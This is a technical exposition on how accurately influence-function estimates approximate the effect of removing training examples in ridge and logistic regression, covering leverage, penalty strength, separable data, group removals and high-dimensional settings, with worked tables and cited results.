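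The second term is the error from curvature in the predicted quantity. It is zero for a test prediction. For a test loss it is never negative, even when the removal lowers the loss, because the loss is convex. The remainder $R$ contains third-order effects in $f$ and is usually smaller.

We can illustrate the terms with an unpenalised model by estimating how removing a negative training example changes the loss on a new example with feature 1.

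| Label of the test example | Influence estimate | Hessian update | Curvature of the loss | Remainder | Newton estimate | Retraining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.400 | +0.044 | +0.025 | −0.003 | 0.466 | 0.588 |
| Positive | −0.100 | −0.011 | +0.025 | −0.003 | −0.089 | −0.105 |

For the negative test example, the corrections for the Hessian update and the curvature of the loss both raise the estimate, and both are needed. The influence estimate captures 68% of the effect and the Newton estimate 79%. For the positive test example, the two corrections have opposite signs. The influence estimate's errors nearly cancel, so it captures 95% of the effect, compared with 85% for the Newton estimate. The influence estimate is closer here by chance, and a different dataset could easily reverse the ranking.

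Koh and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their tests. Influence estimates of test loss were consistently too small only when removal increased the loss. When removal decreased the loss, the curvature term opposed the other errors, so the estimates were no longer consistently too small.

The curvature term is quadratic in the weight change, so a penalty that reduces the weight change shrinks this term faster than the effect itself. For the negative test example, raising $\lambda$ to 1.924 cuts the term from 0.025 to 0.003, and the influence estimate then accounts for 91% of the change in loss.

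### How the penalty changes the data's own curvature

In logistic regression, the penalty adds $\lambda$ to the Hessian and also changes the data's curvature, because it changes the fitted probabilities. Each example supplies more curvature when its probability is near one half, and its curvature shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A weak penalty lets the model's weights grow, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, while a stronger penalty keeps them nearer to one half.

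In the ten-example model, the Hessian rises from 1.6 to 4.15 when $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.924. The penalty adds 1.92 of this directly, and the other 0.62 comes from the examples, whose curvature weights rise from 0.16 to 0.22.

The indirect effect helps here with total curvature, but it can do harm with the leverage of an individual example, because leverage is a share with the example's own curvature in the numerator. Analysts have long known that leverage can look low when the fit is confident. SAS's software manual, *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, cautions that a fitted probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 can greatly reduce an observation's leverage. Newsom's *Diagnostics* (2025) notes that this also affects other diagnostics computed from leverage.

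A stronger penalty can restore the hidden leverage. The table shows the effect of removing an eleventh example, added to the original ten, that has a positive label and a feature value of 5. Its score is five times the weight, so without a penalty the model gives its label a probability close to 1.

| $\lambda$ | Fitted probability | Curvature weight | Leverage | Retraining effect on the weight | Influence estimate | Fraction captured |
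|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.5% | −0.0030 | −0.0030 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 7.7% | −0.0168 | −0.0156 | 93% |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.124 | 23% | −0.0693 | −0.0535 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.615 | 0.237 | 10% | −0.0367 | −0.0329 | 90% |

Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=8$, the influence estimate for this example falls from 99% of the true change to 77%. The Newton estimate stays within half a percent of retraining in every row, so nearly all the error comes from the outdated Hessian. The leverage comes down again only when the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the example's large feature.

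For the other examples, leverage falls as expected when the penalty grows. Each of the ten with feature 1 has a leverage of 9.9% at $\lambda=0$ and 1.8% at $\lambda=8$. So a stronger penalty can improve the estimates for most of a dataset while worsening them for a few examples with large features that the model fit easily under a weaker penalty.

Removing the eleventh example also moves the weight 23 times as far at $\lambda=8$ as it does without a penalty, because the shrunken weight fits the example less well and its loss gradient is therefore larger. The influence estimate was most accurate when removing the example barely changed the weight.

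### Perfectly separable data

The penalty matters most when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Scaling up those weights always makes the predictions more confident and the loss lower, so without a penalty there is no finite best fit. With a penalty there is one, and *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that its weights grow without limit as the penalty goes to zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) showed in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the direction of the weights approaches that of the separator with the largest margin, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary.

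Both the data's curvature and the penalty's curvature vanish in this limit, so leverage depends on which vanishes faster. A rough scaling argument, short of a theorem, gives an answer. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of example $i$, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ for a positive label and $-1$ for a negative one. The balance of slopes at the fitted weights is then

$$\lambda\hat\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,s_i\,x_i .$$

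The weights grow roughly like $\ln(1/\lambda)$, so the left side is of order $\lambda\ln(1/\lambda)$. On the right, $q_i$ falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. An example twice as far away as the nearest ones has a negligible $q_i$, of order $\lambda^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The nearest examples must therefore account for nearly all of the sum, so their $q_i$ must be of order $\lambda\ln(1/\lambda)$. The curvature weight is $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is close to $q_i$ when $q_i$ is small.

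The curvature of the nearest examples thus shrinks slightly more slowly than the penalty, and exceeds it by a factor of order $\ln(1/\lambda)$. If the features of these examples are linearly independent, each example constrains a direction that the others leave free. Removing it leaves little besides the penalty to resist movement in that direction, so its leverage slowly approaches 1, with a remaining gap of order $1/\ln(1/\lambda)$. If several of the nearest examples have features that point in the same direction, they share the leverage. The leverage of examples further from the boundary approaches 0.

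Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) support part of the argument in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. They prove that the weights follow $\ln(1/\lambda)$ times the maximum-margin solution, with a discrepancy of order $\ln\ln(1/\lambda)$. Their proof is for the exponential loss, and they expect it to extend to losses with similar tails, including the logistic loss. The discrepancy multiplies the $q_i$ of the nearest examples by an extra factor of $\ln(1/\lambda)$, compared with the value of about $\lambda$ they would have if their scores were exactly $\ln(1/\lambda)$.

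For the second result, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) showed in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that the largest step size at which gradient descent converges near the minimum is of order $1/(\lambda\ln(1/\lambda))$. This holds when the examples that determine the maximum-margin boundary span the same space as all the data. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only for steps shorter than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. That eigenvalue must therefore be of order $\lambda\ln(1/\lambda)$, which confirms the scaling argument's prediction for the largest curvature. (Their $\lambda$ is the penalty per example, which for a fixed dataset changes only the constants.) The result does not check the individual leverages.

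One separable case has an exact solution. Suppose every example has a positive label and a feature vector of length 1, and the feature vectors are all perpendicular to each other. Each example then independently determines its own weight $\theta$ through $\lambda\theta=1-p$, and its leverage is $\theta p/(1+\theta p)$. Removing the example returns its weight to zero, because only the penalty remains in that direction.

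| $\lambda$ | Leverage | Retraining effect on the weight | Influence estimate | Fraction captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | −0.40 | −0.32 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 76% | −3.36 | −0.79 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 88% | −7.23 | −0.88 | 12% |
| 0.00000001 | 94% | −15.67 | −0.94 | 6% |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the true change grows without limit while the influence estimate levels off at −1. The Newton estimate is exact in every row because, once the example is removed, only the quadratic penalty remains in its direction. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 lowers the fraction of the true change that the influence estimate captures from 81% to 24%, and reducing it by a further factor of a million lowers that fraction only to 6%.

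## Removing groups of similar examples

The influence estimate for a group's effect on a test prediction or test loss is the sum of the estimates for its members. This sum is inaccurate when the examples are similar, because removing one changes the effect of removing the next. Each removal reduces the curvature in a direction the examples share, so each example still in the dataset contributes a larger share of the remaining curvature in that direction.

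Suppose 100 examples in a linear regression have the same feature vector, and neither a penalty nor any other example constrains the model in that direction. Each has a leverage of 1%, so the estimate for removing any one of them is 1% too small. The estimate for removing 99 of them, which is the sum of their individual estimates, is 99% too small. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining.

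### The group leverage matrix

Ridge regression again gives an exact answer. Let $X_W$ hold the feature vectors of the $k$ removed examples as its rows, and let $r_W$ be the list of their residuals. The steps that led to the formula for one example now give

$$(A-X_W^\top X_W)(\hat\theta_{-W}-\hat\theta)=-X_W^\top r_W .$$

Define $M=X_WA^{-1}X_W^\top$. Multiplying out shows that $(A-X_W^\top X_W)A^{-1}X_W^\top=X_W^\top(I-M)$, and so

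$$\hat\theta_{-W}-\hat\theta=-A^{-1}X_W^\top(I-M)^{-1}r_W,\qquad \text{influence estimate}=-A^{-1}X_W^\top r_W .$$

The influence estimate for a group omits the factor $(I-M)^{-1}$, just as the estimate for a single example with leverage $h$ omits $1/(1-h)$. $M$ is the group leverage matrix. Its diagonal entries are the members' ordinary leverages, and its off-diagonal entries are cross-leverages. A cross-leverage is the change in the prediction for one member when another member's target rises by one unit.

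The missing factor, $(I-M)^{-1}$, converts the group's fitted residuals $r_W$ into the residuals the group would have if the model had not been trained on it. Cao and Stringer (2026) use this identity in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* to compute cross-validation errors from a single fit. The exact change is therefore the influence formula with these held-out residuals in place of the fitted ones. A model trained on a cluster of similar examples fits them better than it otherwise would, and the influence estimate uses the resulting small residuals without correcting for this.

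Each eigenvalue of $M$ is the share of the objective's total curvature that the group supplies in a particular direction. The largest, $s$, is the greatest such share in any direction, and the estimate captures only a fraction $1-s$ of a change in the weights along that direction. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the members' leverages. If the members have perpendicular features and no cross-leverage, each eigenvalue is one member's leverage, but if they all have the same features, one eigenvalue equals the whole sum.

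### Nine of ten identical examples

Suppose ten examples share one feature vector of length 1, and every other example in the dataset is perpendicular to it. The objective has curvature $10+\lambda$ in that direction. Removing nine of the ten leaves $1+\lambda$, so the true change is $(10+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ times the influence estimate. The ratio doesn't depend on the targets, but the table needs some, so let the nine have target 1 and the one that stays have target 0. (If all ten targets were equal and there were no penalty, the residuals would be zero and so would both the change and the estimate.)

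| $\lambda$ | Leverage of each example | Group's share of the curvature | Retraining effect on the weight | Influence estimate | Effect divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.900 | −0.090 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.450 | −0.248 | 1.82 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.090 | −0.082 | 1.10 |

For a single removal, the estimate would be too small by only 10%, 5% and 1%. Correcting each example for its own leverage before adding up barely helps. The exact effects of removing each of the nine examples alone sum to −0.100 without a penalty and −0.261 at $\lambda=10$, while removing all nine together gives −0.900 and −0.450. The rescaled influence estimate is also a sum of single effects, so it has the same problem.

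*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) shows that removing $c$ copies of an example has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one copy, a ratio that always exceeds $c$. In the ten-example case, removing nine examples moves the weight 81 times as far as removing one when there is no penalty, 15.5 times as far at $\lambda=10$, and 9.8 times as far at $\lambda=90$, compared with nine times if the effects were additive.

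The members' leverages alone don't determine the error. If we remove one example from each of nine such clusters of ten, with each cluster perpendicular to the others, the nine removed examples again have a leverage of 0.1 each at $\lambda=0$, but the true change is only 1.11 times the estimate.

Adding higher-order terms to the influence estimate works well only when the group's share is moderate. The missing inverse has the series

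$$(I-M)^{-1}=I+M+M^2+\cdots$$

and Hu and colleagues prove that keeping the first $m$ terms is the same as extrapolating the gradual removal to order $m$. The influence estimate keeps only $I$. In a direction where the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, $m$ terms capture a fraction $1-s^m$ of the change. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed a second-order correction for groups, in a version that also keeps the total weight of the data fixed. For the nine removed examples, two terms of the series would capture 19% of the change at $\lambda=0$, 80% at $\lambda=10$ and 99% at $\lambda=90$. Capturing 90% takes 22 terms, three terms and one term respectively.

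To guarantee an accurate group estimate, the penalty has to be large relative to the whole group, so a value that is ample for single removals can be far too weak for a big cluster. The total curvature in any direction is at least the group's own curvature plus $\lambda$, so if the group's curvature is at most $S$ in every direction, its share is at most $S/(S+\lambda)$. For $k$ copies of a unit-length example, $S=k$, and a penalty of $9k$ guarantees an error of at most 10%. In logistic regression, where each example's curvature weight is at most one quarter, a penalty of $2.25k$ keeps the group's share to at most 10%. A stronger penalty also shrinks the fitted weight. In the table, raising $\lambda$ to 90 reduces it from 0.9 to 0.09.

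### Reinforcing and offsetting pairs

Removals interact when examples have similar features, but the direction of the interaction also depends on the residuals. Suppose two examples each have leverage 0.3, with a cross-leverage of 0.25. If both have residual $r$, removing them together gives held-out residuals of $r/(1-0.3-0.25)$, or $2.22r$. If their residuals are $r$ and $-r$, the held-out residuals are only $1.05r$ in size. Removing either example alone would give $1.43r$. When the residuals have the same sign, both targets move the prediction in the same direction, so each example reduces the other's residual. When the signs are opposite, their effects on the fit partly cancel, so removing both changes it little.

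Hu and colleagues call it amplification when a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects, and cancellation when removing a group has less effect than removing only some of its members. They prove that either can stop a search from finding the most influential group, even when the search ranks examples by the exact effect of removing each one alone. Their proofs are for regression without a penalty.

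With one feature, the role of the penalty in such a search is easy to see. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the effect of a group as its summed gradient divided by the curvature left behind. With a ridge penalty, the decrease in the weight is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in W}x_ir_i}{\lambda+\sum_{j\notin W}x_j^2}.$$

The $k$ examples whose removal lowers the weight most are those with the highest values of $x_ir_i+\eta x_i^2$, where $\eta$ is the largest decrease that removing any group of size $k$ can achieve. An example can be in this group because of its gradient, which gives the first term, or because of the curvature lost when it is removed, which gives the second. An influence ranking uses only the first term. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, $\eta$ goes to zero and the two rankings agree, apart from near-ties.

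Without a penalty, the failures also occur in fairly ordinary data. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where dropping less than 1% of the data reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. Methods that add up single effects missed some of these cases, for example when a small clump of points lay far from the rest. Only a method that removed one point at a time and refitted after each removal passed all their tests. Konrad and Kuschnig show with a five-point example that even this method can fail. The point with the largest single effect is not in the most influential group of three, so a search that starts by removing it cannot find that group.

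Data without clusters leave less room for this. In their analysis of logistic regression on Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins also compared random groups with the worst possible groups, for $k$ and $d$ both far below $\sqrt n$. The gap between the Newton and influence estimates is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)}{n^2}\ \text{ for random groups},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{k}\,\big(k\sqrt{k}+d\sqrt{d}\big)}{n^2}\ \text{ for the worst},$$

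ignoring logarithmic factors. With fewer removed examples than features, the two are of the same order. With 100 times as many removed examples as features, the worst gap is roughly ten times the typical one, up to constants. Gaussian features contain few near-duplicates, so real data with clusters could well be worse.

Removed examples also interact when the quantity being estimated is a curved function of the weights, such as the test loss, even if the estimated weights are accurate. Heo and colleagues add an estimate of the curvature term from the previous section and split it into one part for each pair of removed examples. In logistic regression, if two examples push the model along similar directions, their part is positive when their labels agree and negative when they differ. The correction does not change the estimate for the nine removed examples above, because the quantity estimated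 there is the weight itself, which is not curved, and all the error comes from the outdated Hessian.

### Bounds for copies of one example and for the self-loss

For logistic regression there is no exact formula for retraining, so Koh and colleagues bound the Newton estimate in terms of the influence estimate. Their Proposition 4 covers the removal of $k$ copies of one example and the effect on a test prediction. The Newton estimate is then the influence estimate divided by $1-kh$. Here $kh$ is the copies' share of the curvature in their direction, which, as before, is at most $\sigma_{\max}/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, with $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of the data's curvature. The Newton estimate therefore has the same sign as the influence estimate and is between

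$$1\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

times as large.

Proposition 3 covers the self-loss, and there the removed examples may be any group at all. Up to a remainder from the third derivatives of the loss, the Newton estimate is between

$$1\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\frac{3\sigma_{\max}}{2\lambda}+\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

times the influence estimate. This upper factor is the earlier ridge result for the self-loss, pushed to its limit. In a direction where the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the ratio is $(2-s)/(2(1-s)^2)$, and putting in the largest possible share, $\sigma_{\max}/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, gives the expression above. The squared term appears because the self-loss is curved, so an error in the weights enters it twice.

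On a plot of Newton estimates against influence estimates, the points lie in a cone between two lines under each proposition. Both cones narrow as $\lambda$ grows, because the penalty adds curvature that remains whichever examples are removed. At ordinary penalties, however, the cones are wide, so the bounds are loose.

| $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$ | Upper factor, copies of one example | Upper factor, self-loss |
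|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 66 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.16 |

An upper factor of 5,151 gives almost no information about the size of the effect. Lowering the factor for copies to 1.1 requires a penalty ten times the data's largest curvature. In ridge regression, that penalty would shrink the weights in every direction to at most one eleventh of their unpenalised values, so the guarantee is tight only when the model hardly fits the data.

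Much of the looseness comes from $\sigma_{\max}$, the curvature in the steepest direction of the whole dataset, which may be unrelated to the group. Suppose the dataset with the ten identical examples also has a perpendicular direction with curvature 1,000. At $\lambda=10$ the upper factor is 101, but the true factor for the nine removed examples is still 1.82. The argument remains valid if we replace $\sigma_{\max}$ with the largest eigenvalue of the group's own curvature, which lowers the upper factor to 1.9.

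Koh and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$ was small in their experiments and that the estimates were far more accurate than the theory guaranteed. Both propositions also compare influence estimates only with the Newton estimate, so extending them to retraining requires a separate bound on the Newton estimate's error.

### Test predictions can have the wrong sign

No such cone exists for test predictions when the group contains different examples. The influence estimate is $v_{\text{test}}^\top v_W$, where $v_{\text{test}}=H^{-1/2}x_{\text{test}}$ and $v_W=H^{-1/2}g_W$. The Newton estimate adds $v_{\text{test}}^\top Dv_W$, where the matrix $D$ accounts for the change in the Hessian when the group is removed. $D$ stretches $v_W$ more in directions where the group supplies more of the curvature, so it can change the vector's direction as well as its length. If $v_{\text{test}}$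 is perpendicular to $v_W$, the influence estimate is zero, but the Newton estimate can be large because $Dv_W$ need not be perpendicular to $v_{\text{test}}$.

This does not happen in the special cases covered by the propositions. Copies of one example all push in the same direction, so $D$ can only lengthen $v_W$. For the self-loss, $v_W$ appears on both sides of the product, and stretching a vector by factors of at least 1 can't reduce its product with the original.

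In a small extension of the ten-example case, the influence estimate can have the wrong sign. The extension adds a second feature and ten unit-length examples along it, one with target −5 and nine with target 0. The removed group consists of the original nine examples and the one with target −5, and the prediction is for a test example with the value 1 for both features. Each cell gives the retraining effect, with the influence estimate in brackets.

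| $\lambda$ | Change in the original weight | Change in the new weight | Change in the test prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 (−0.09) | +0.50 (+0.45) | −0.40 (+0.36) |
| 10 | −0.45 (−0.25) | +0.25 (+0.24) | −0.20 (−0.01) |
| 90 | −0.09 (−0.08) | +0.05 (+0.05) | −0.04 (−0.03) |

The estimate for each weight has the right sign, but it misses 90% of the change in one weight and 10% in the other. The two changes have opposite effects on the prediction, so the estimate for the prediction has the wrong sign, and it stays wrong until $\lambda$ reaches 9. Even at $\lambda=90$, the estimate for the prediction is 19% too small, a larger error than for either weight.

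Koh and colleagues built a counterexample from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in 60 dimensions, one for each class, with means one unit apart. They drew 60 examples per class and fitted a logistic regression with $\lambda=0.001$. For every pair of training examples, they computed the influence and Newton estimates of the weight change, and kept the 120 pairs with the largest angles between the two. They then solved for a test point at which the two estimates would be as close to uncorrelated as possible. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs.

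This construction was adversarial, as the paper states. It used 120 pairs chosen from 7,140, a test point designed after that choice, and almost no L2 penalty. It proves that a general guarantee is impossible but does not show how often the problem occurs.

### Why rankings can survive large errors

Influence estimates can rank groups incorrectly even when every estimate has the right sign. In Koh and colleagues' second counterexample, the training set consists of copies of four points, one from each class on each of two perpendicular axes, and the test point is $(1,1)$. Every group consists of copies of a single point, so Proposition 4 applies. Koh and colleagues chose the points' distances from the origin to make the factor $1/(1-kh)$ large on one axis and small on the other. The groups therefore fall on two separate lines when their Newton estimates are plotted against their influence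 estimates, and a group with a small influence estimate can have a larger Newton estimate than a group with a large influence estimate.

The same failure occurs in ridge regression. The table compares how much two removals lower the prediction for a test example at $(1,1)$, again with the influence estimate in brackets. The first removes nine of the ten identical examples. The second removes nine of 100 examples that share the same input on a perpendicular axis, where the nine have target 5 and the other 91 have target 0.

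| $\lambda$ | Nine of ten removed | Nine of 100 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.41) |
| 10 | 0.45 (0.25) | 0.41 (0.38) |
| 90 | 0.09 (0.08) | 0.24 (0.23) |

The estimates rank the groups incorrectly at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=10$, and correctly at $\lambda=90$. This is partly because the estimates become more accurate, but also because the penalty reverses the true order by shrinking the weight that depends on only ten examples much more than the one that depends on 100.

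If the missing factor were the same for all groups, influence estimates would rank the groups perfectly, however large the factor was. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why the estimates so often rank groups well but underestimate their effects. The estimates are too small because each example's factor $1/(1-h)$ is greater than 1, but they are roughly proportional to the true effects if most examples have similar factors.

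The factors need not be equal. If they all lie between 1 and 1.5, any two groups whose estimates have the same sign and differ by more than a factor of 1.5 are ranked correctly. When a test includes both tiny groups and groups of a quarter of the data, most pairs differ by more than that. The ranking also stays correct if the factor rises with the estimate, because the actual effect then rises with the estimate too, though not linearly. This may happen when larger groups have larger effects and also remove a larger share of the curvature. So a high rank correlation over groups of very different sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, and comparing groups of similar size and effect is a harder test.

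The estimates can put groups in the wrong order when different kinds of group have different factors, for example when some are tight clusters and others are random samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this on a classifier of cat and dog photographs, where the relationship between estimate and effect depended on how they had selected the groups. A stronger penalty helps by bringing all the factors closer to 1, so they can differ less, and Koh and colleagues found that rank correlations generally rose with $\lambda$.

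## Models with as many features as examples, and a correction for them

Influence estimates understate the effect of removing examples by an amount that depends on leverage. The leverages in a dataset have a known total, which is large when a model has about as many features as examples. The estimate can then miss most of the effect of removing even one example. A simple correction recovers most of the missing effect and works at much weaker penalties than the uncorrected estimate does.

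### Leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom

In ridge regression, the leverage of example $i$ is the sum over directions $j$ of $u_{ij}^2\,d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$, where $d_j^2$ is the data's curvature in that direction and $u_{ij}^2$ is the example's share of it. In each direction the shares of all the examples add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i=\sum_j\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

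This total is the model's effective degrees of freedom, or df. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the data's curvature along it is far above $\lambda$, as half a parameter if the curvature equals $\lambda$, and as almost nothing if it is far below. Without a penalty, df is normally the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller.

The average leverage is df$/n$. In ridge regression, the relative error in the estimated weight change from removing one example equals that example's leverage, so df$/n$ is exactly the average relative error. In logistic regression, the formula for df uses the eigenvalues of the data's curvature in place of $d_j^2$, and df$/n$ is the average gap between the influence and Newton estimates, as a share of the Newton estimate.

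The penalty strength alone is a poor predictor of this average. All four datasets below have $\lambda=10$, and for simplicity, each contributes equal curvature in every direction it constrains.

| Examples | Features | Curvature per direction | Effective degrees of freedom | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 100, all divided by $\sqrt{1000}$ | 1 | 9 | 0.9% |
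| 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 995 | 99.5% |

The first two rows differ only in the units of the features, but the penalty is negligible in one and strong in the other. In the third row, the penalty is even weaker relative to the data than in the first, but the average error is about 100 times smaller because 100 times as many examples share the same directions. In the last row, each example has a direction that the other examples barely share.

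An average can hide a few extreme examples, as in Tipton's skewed designs. It is most informative when the examples have similar leverages, as they usually do with random features that lack heavy tails.

### When features and examples grow together

The classical case for influence functions keeps the number of features $p$ fixed while $n$ grows. The average leverage is then at most $p/n$, which goes to zero, so the estimate becomes accurate with or without a penalty. Zou and colleagues studied what happens when $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio. Their theorem assumes Gaussian features, a smooth convex loss and a smooth, strongly convex penalty such as ridge. For the loss on a new test example, it states that

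$$\text{influence estimate}=(1-h_i)\times\text{retraining effect}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The retraining effect is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the smaller terms are of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The relative error therefore stays near $h_i$ as the dataset grows, as long as the number of features grows in proportion.

This extends the ridge result to a much wider class of losses and to a curved quantity, the test loss. The effect of the curvature becomes negligible because removing one example changes the prediction for an unrelated test example by only about $1/\sqrt n$, and the curvature term depends on the square of that change. This argument does not apply to the self-loss, because removing an example can change its own prediction by an amount that does not shrink with $n$.

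Under the theorem's scaling, leverage is of order $1/(1+\lambda)$. The features have variance of order $1/p$, so the length of each feature vector and the largest curvature of the data stay roughly constant as $p$ grows. A penalty of 10 is therefore strong. For features of variance 1, $\lambda/p$ replaces $\lambda$ in the formula, so with 2,000 features the equivalent of a penalty of 10 would be 20,000.

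Zou and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated logistic regression with twice as many features as examples (500, 1,000 and 2,000 features for 250, 500 and 1,000 examples). They drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution, removed each training example in turn, and measured the effect on the loss at 100 test points. Their corrected estimate, Newfluence, evaluates the true test loss at the Newton-estimated weights.

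For each test point, they compared the estimated and actual orders of the training examples using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| $\lambda$ | df$/p$ | Average leverage | Kendall's tau, influence | Kendall's tau, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.344 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zou and colleagues report df$/p$, which understates the problem when features outnumber examples. Here $p = 2n$ and df cannot exceed $n$, so df$/p$ cannot exceed 0.5. Doubling it gives the average leverage, df$/n$.

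At $\lambda=0.01$, tau was 0.88, meaning the influence estimates ordered 94% of pairs correctly. But the average leverage was 0.69, so the typical estimate was only about a third of the true effect. This error barely lowers the rank correlation because Gaussian examples have similar leverages and all the estimates shrink by similar factors.

The perfect ranking at $\lambda=10$ came from a model that had learned little. By a rough calculation from the simulation's set-up, the model gave a typical training label a probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Newfluence ranked the examples almost perfectly at the weak penalty too.

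### How large the actual effects are

The theorem relates the estimate to the effect of retraining, but does not describe how that effect varies across a dataset. Cui studied this variation for ridge-penalised models with a smooth convex loss and independent Gaussian features. Cui measures each example's effect as $n$ times the squared distance that the weights move when that example is removed, and proves that the distribution of this quantity over the training set converges to a fixed limit as $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow, again at a fixed ratio.

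Let $z_i$ be the model's score for example $i$ when the example is in the training set, and $z_i^{\text{out}}$ its score when it is not. Write $\ell_i'$ for the slope of the example's loss with respect to the score. In the limit,

$$n\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\|^2\approx V_2\,\ell_i'(z_i)^2,\qquad z_i=z_i^{\text{out}}-V_1\,\ell_i'(z_i).$$

The second equation describes how training on an example moves its score towards its label. The constants $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sums of the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}$ and $H^{-2}$, each divided by $n$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the averaged objective.

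The penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to every eigenvalue of this Hessian, which lowers $V_1$ and $V_2$ and makes the weights move less. It also changes the scores and the slopes, because it changes the length of the fitted weights and how well they line up with the true ones. Beyond a certain point, a stronger penalty makes the model fit the examples worse, which steepens the slopes and partly offsets the effect of the larger eigenvalues.

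Cui's equation for $V_1$ also contains the effective degrees of freedom. At the fitted weights it amounts to

$$\frac{\text{df}}{n}=\frac dn-\frac{\lambda}{n}V_1 .$$

For squared loss everything has a closed form. Every example has nearly the same leverage, $V_1/(1+V_1)$, and the squared movements follow a scaled chi-squared distribution whose mean is

$$V_2\,(1-h)^2\times\text{test error}.$$

The next table shows this for twice as many examples as features and noise as large as the signal. A model that always predicts zero would have a test error of 2.

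| Penalty per example ($\lambda/n$) | Leverage | Mean squared test error | Mean of $n\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\|^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1.84 | 0.007 |

A penalty of 0.5 gives the lowest test error in this setting, and the influence estimate is still 29% too small there. Bringing the error below 5% takes a penalty so strong that the model gives up most of its predictive power. So choosing the penalty for prediction does not by itself make influence estimates accurate. (Squared loss falls outside the technical conditions of Cui's proof, and the version with noise rests on a conjecture in the appendix.)

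In logistic regression the leverages differ between examples, so influence can understate the effect of the more important examples by more, which is the danger that Zou and colleagues warn about. Suppose $V_1=4$ and two examples, one negative and one positive, both have a held-out score of 2, so the model trained without each one gives it a 0.88 probability of being positive. Training on the negative example pulls its score down to 0, where the curvature weight is 0.25 and the leverage is 50%. Training on the positive one raises its score to 2.35, where the leverage is 24%. Removing the negative example moves the weights 5.7 times as far as removing the positive one, but the influence estimates differ by a factor of only 3.8.

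Cui's simulation with 8,000 examples and 4,000 features agreed well with the predicted curve for logistic loss. Most examples had small effects, but a few had much larger ones. The average effect was greatest near the decision boundary. At a given distance from the boundary, misclassified examples had much larger effects than correctly classified ones. The analysis covers only single removals, and removing groups of examples remains an open problem.

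### The correction comes from cross-validation

Dividing by $1-h$ is an old idea in regression diagnostics, but its use in models with many features comes from work on cross-validation. Rad and Maleki wanted to estimate prediction error when $p$ is comparable to $n$ or larger. The usual five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation is unreliable there because each fit leaves out too much of the training data. In their example with 250 observations and 1,000 features, it clearly overstated the error. Leaving out one observation at a time avoids most of this bias but requires $n$ fits.

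Approximate leave-one-out replaces each refit with a Newton step from the full fit. The Sherman–Morrison identity allows one matrix inverse to be reused for every example. With 10,000 examples and 2,000 features, this reduces computation by a factor of roughly 1,700 compared with computing a new inverse for each example, ignoring constants.

Rad and Maleki prove that the resulting error estimate converges to exact leave-one-out cross-validation as $n$ and $p$ grow together, without assuming that most of the true weights are zero. The method is exact for ridge regression, and *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) adds that a version for the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, is also exact if removing the example changes no weight's sign and sets none to zero.

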